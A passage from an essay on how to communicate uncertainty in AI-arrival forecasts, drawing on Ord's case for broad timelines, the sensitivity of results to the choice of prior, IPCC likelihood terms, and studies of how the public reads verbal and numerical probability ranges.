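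In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that forecasters should give a wide spread of dates. Informed people disagree so much, he writes, that a narrow forecast would give one's peers almost no chance of being right. Many of those peers also have wide forecasts. Before his latest update, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

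A wide range of dates is better than a single year, but it still depends on one prior. Before accounting for any evidence about recent progress, Laplace's prior gives an even chance of AGI by 2097, while Davidson's 1/300 gives an even chance by 2395. Both forecasts are extremely broad, but a reader who saw only one wouldn't know how much the date changes under the other prior.

Ord also warns officials not to pick whichever date in the range they like best. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor shouldn't ignore the risk just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Likewise, a minister shouldn't pick the most convenient cell in the table.

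### How readers understand dates, words and ranges

Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five years, even if the forecaster meant a median with a long tail. Once the named year has passed, they will complain that the forecast was wrong.

Words are at least as easy to misread. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 report that described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". He had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

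The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent this by defining its terms. "Very unlikely" means 0–10%, "unlikely" means 0–33%, "about as likely as not" means 33–66%, and "likely" means 66–100%. With a Bayes factor of 5, the first prior would make the 2039 system very unlikely, the second and third would make it unlikely, and the fourth would make it about as likely as not.

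A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The two scales are easy to confuse because scientists can have high confidence that something is very unlikely. The IPCC's 2010 guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for findings with high or very high confidence. The 2039 forecast would not qualify, so an author following the guidance would describe the evidence and assumptions instead of using a likelihood term.

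Defining terms such as "very unlikely" doesn't help much if readers ignore the definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked members of the public to estimate the probabilities expressed by sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and varied with their politics and views on climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the term brought the answers closer to the official meaning, whatever people's views. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Someone who calls the 2039 system "very unlikely" should therefore expect readers to think of a probability above 10%, and should give the number as well.

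One problem with numerical ranges is that people differ widely in how they interpret them, as *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found. Some think all the values in a range are equally likely, while others think the middle is more likely than the ends, especially if the range comes with a best estimate.

The ends of the 5.7–47.8% range are the results of the lowest and highest priors that the analyst chose to include. The range is not a confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, and nobody has worked out how likely the right answer is to lie within it.

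The midpoint also depends on the scale we use and the priors we include. It is 27% if we average the two probabilities, but 19% if we take the midpoint on the log-odds scale. Removing Laplace's prior lowers the ordinary midpoint to 17%, even though the evidence about AI is the same. Listing each prior next to its result makes readers less likely to mistake the range for a measurement with a margin of error.

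In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that telling people a figure was uncertain reduced their trust only slightly, and that most of the loss came from describing the uncertainty in words. These findings, reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, are relevant to officials who may worry that admitting so much uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. However, the experiments were about existing facts such as unemployment and migration, and people may react differently to a forecast whose range runs from 6% to 48%.
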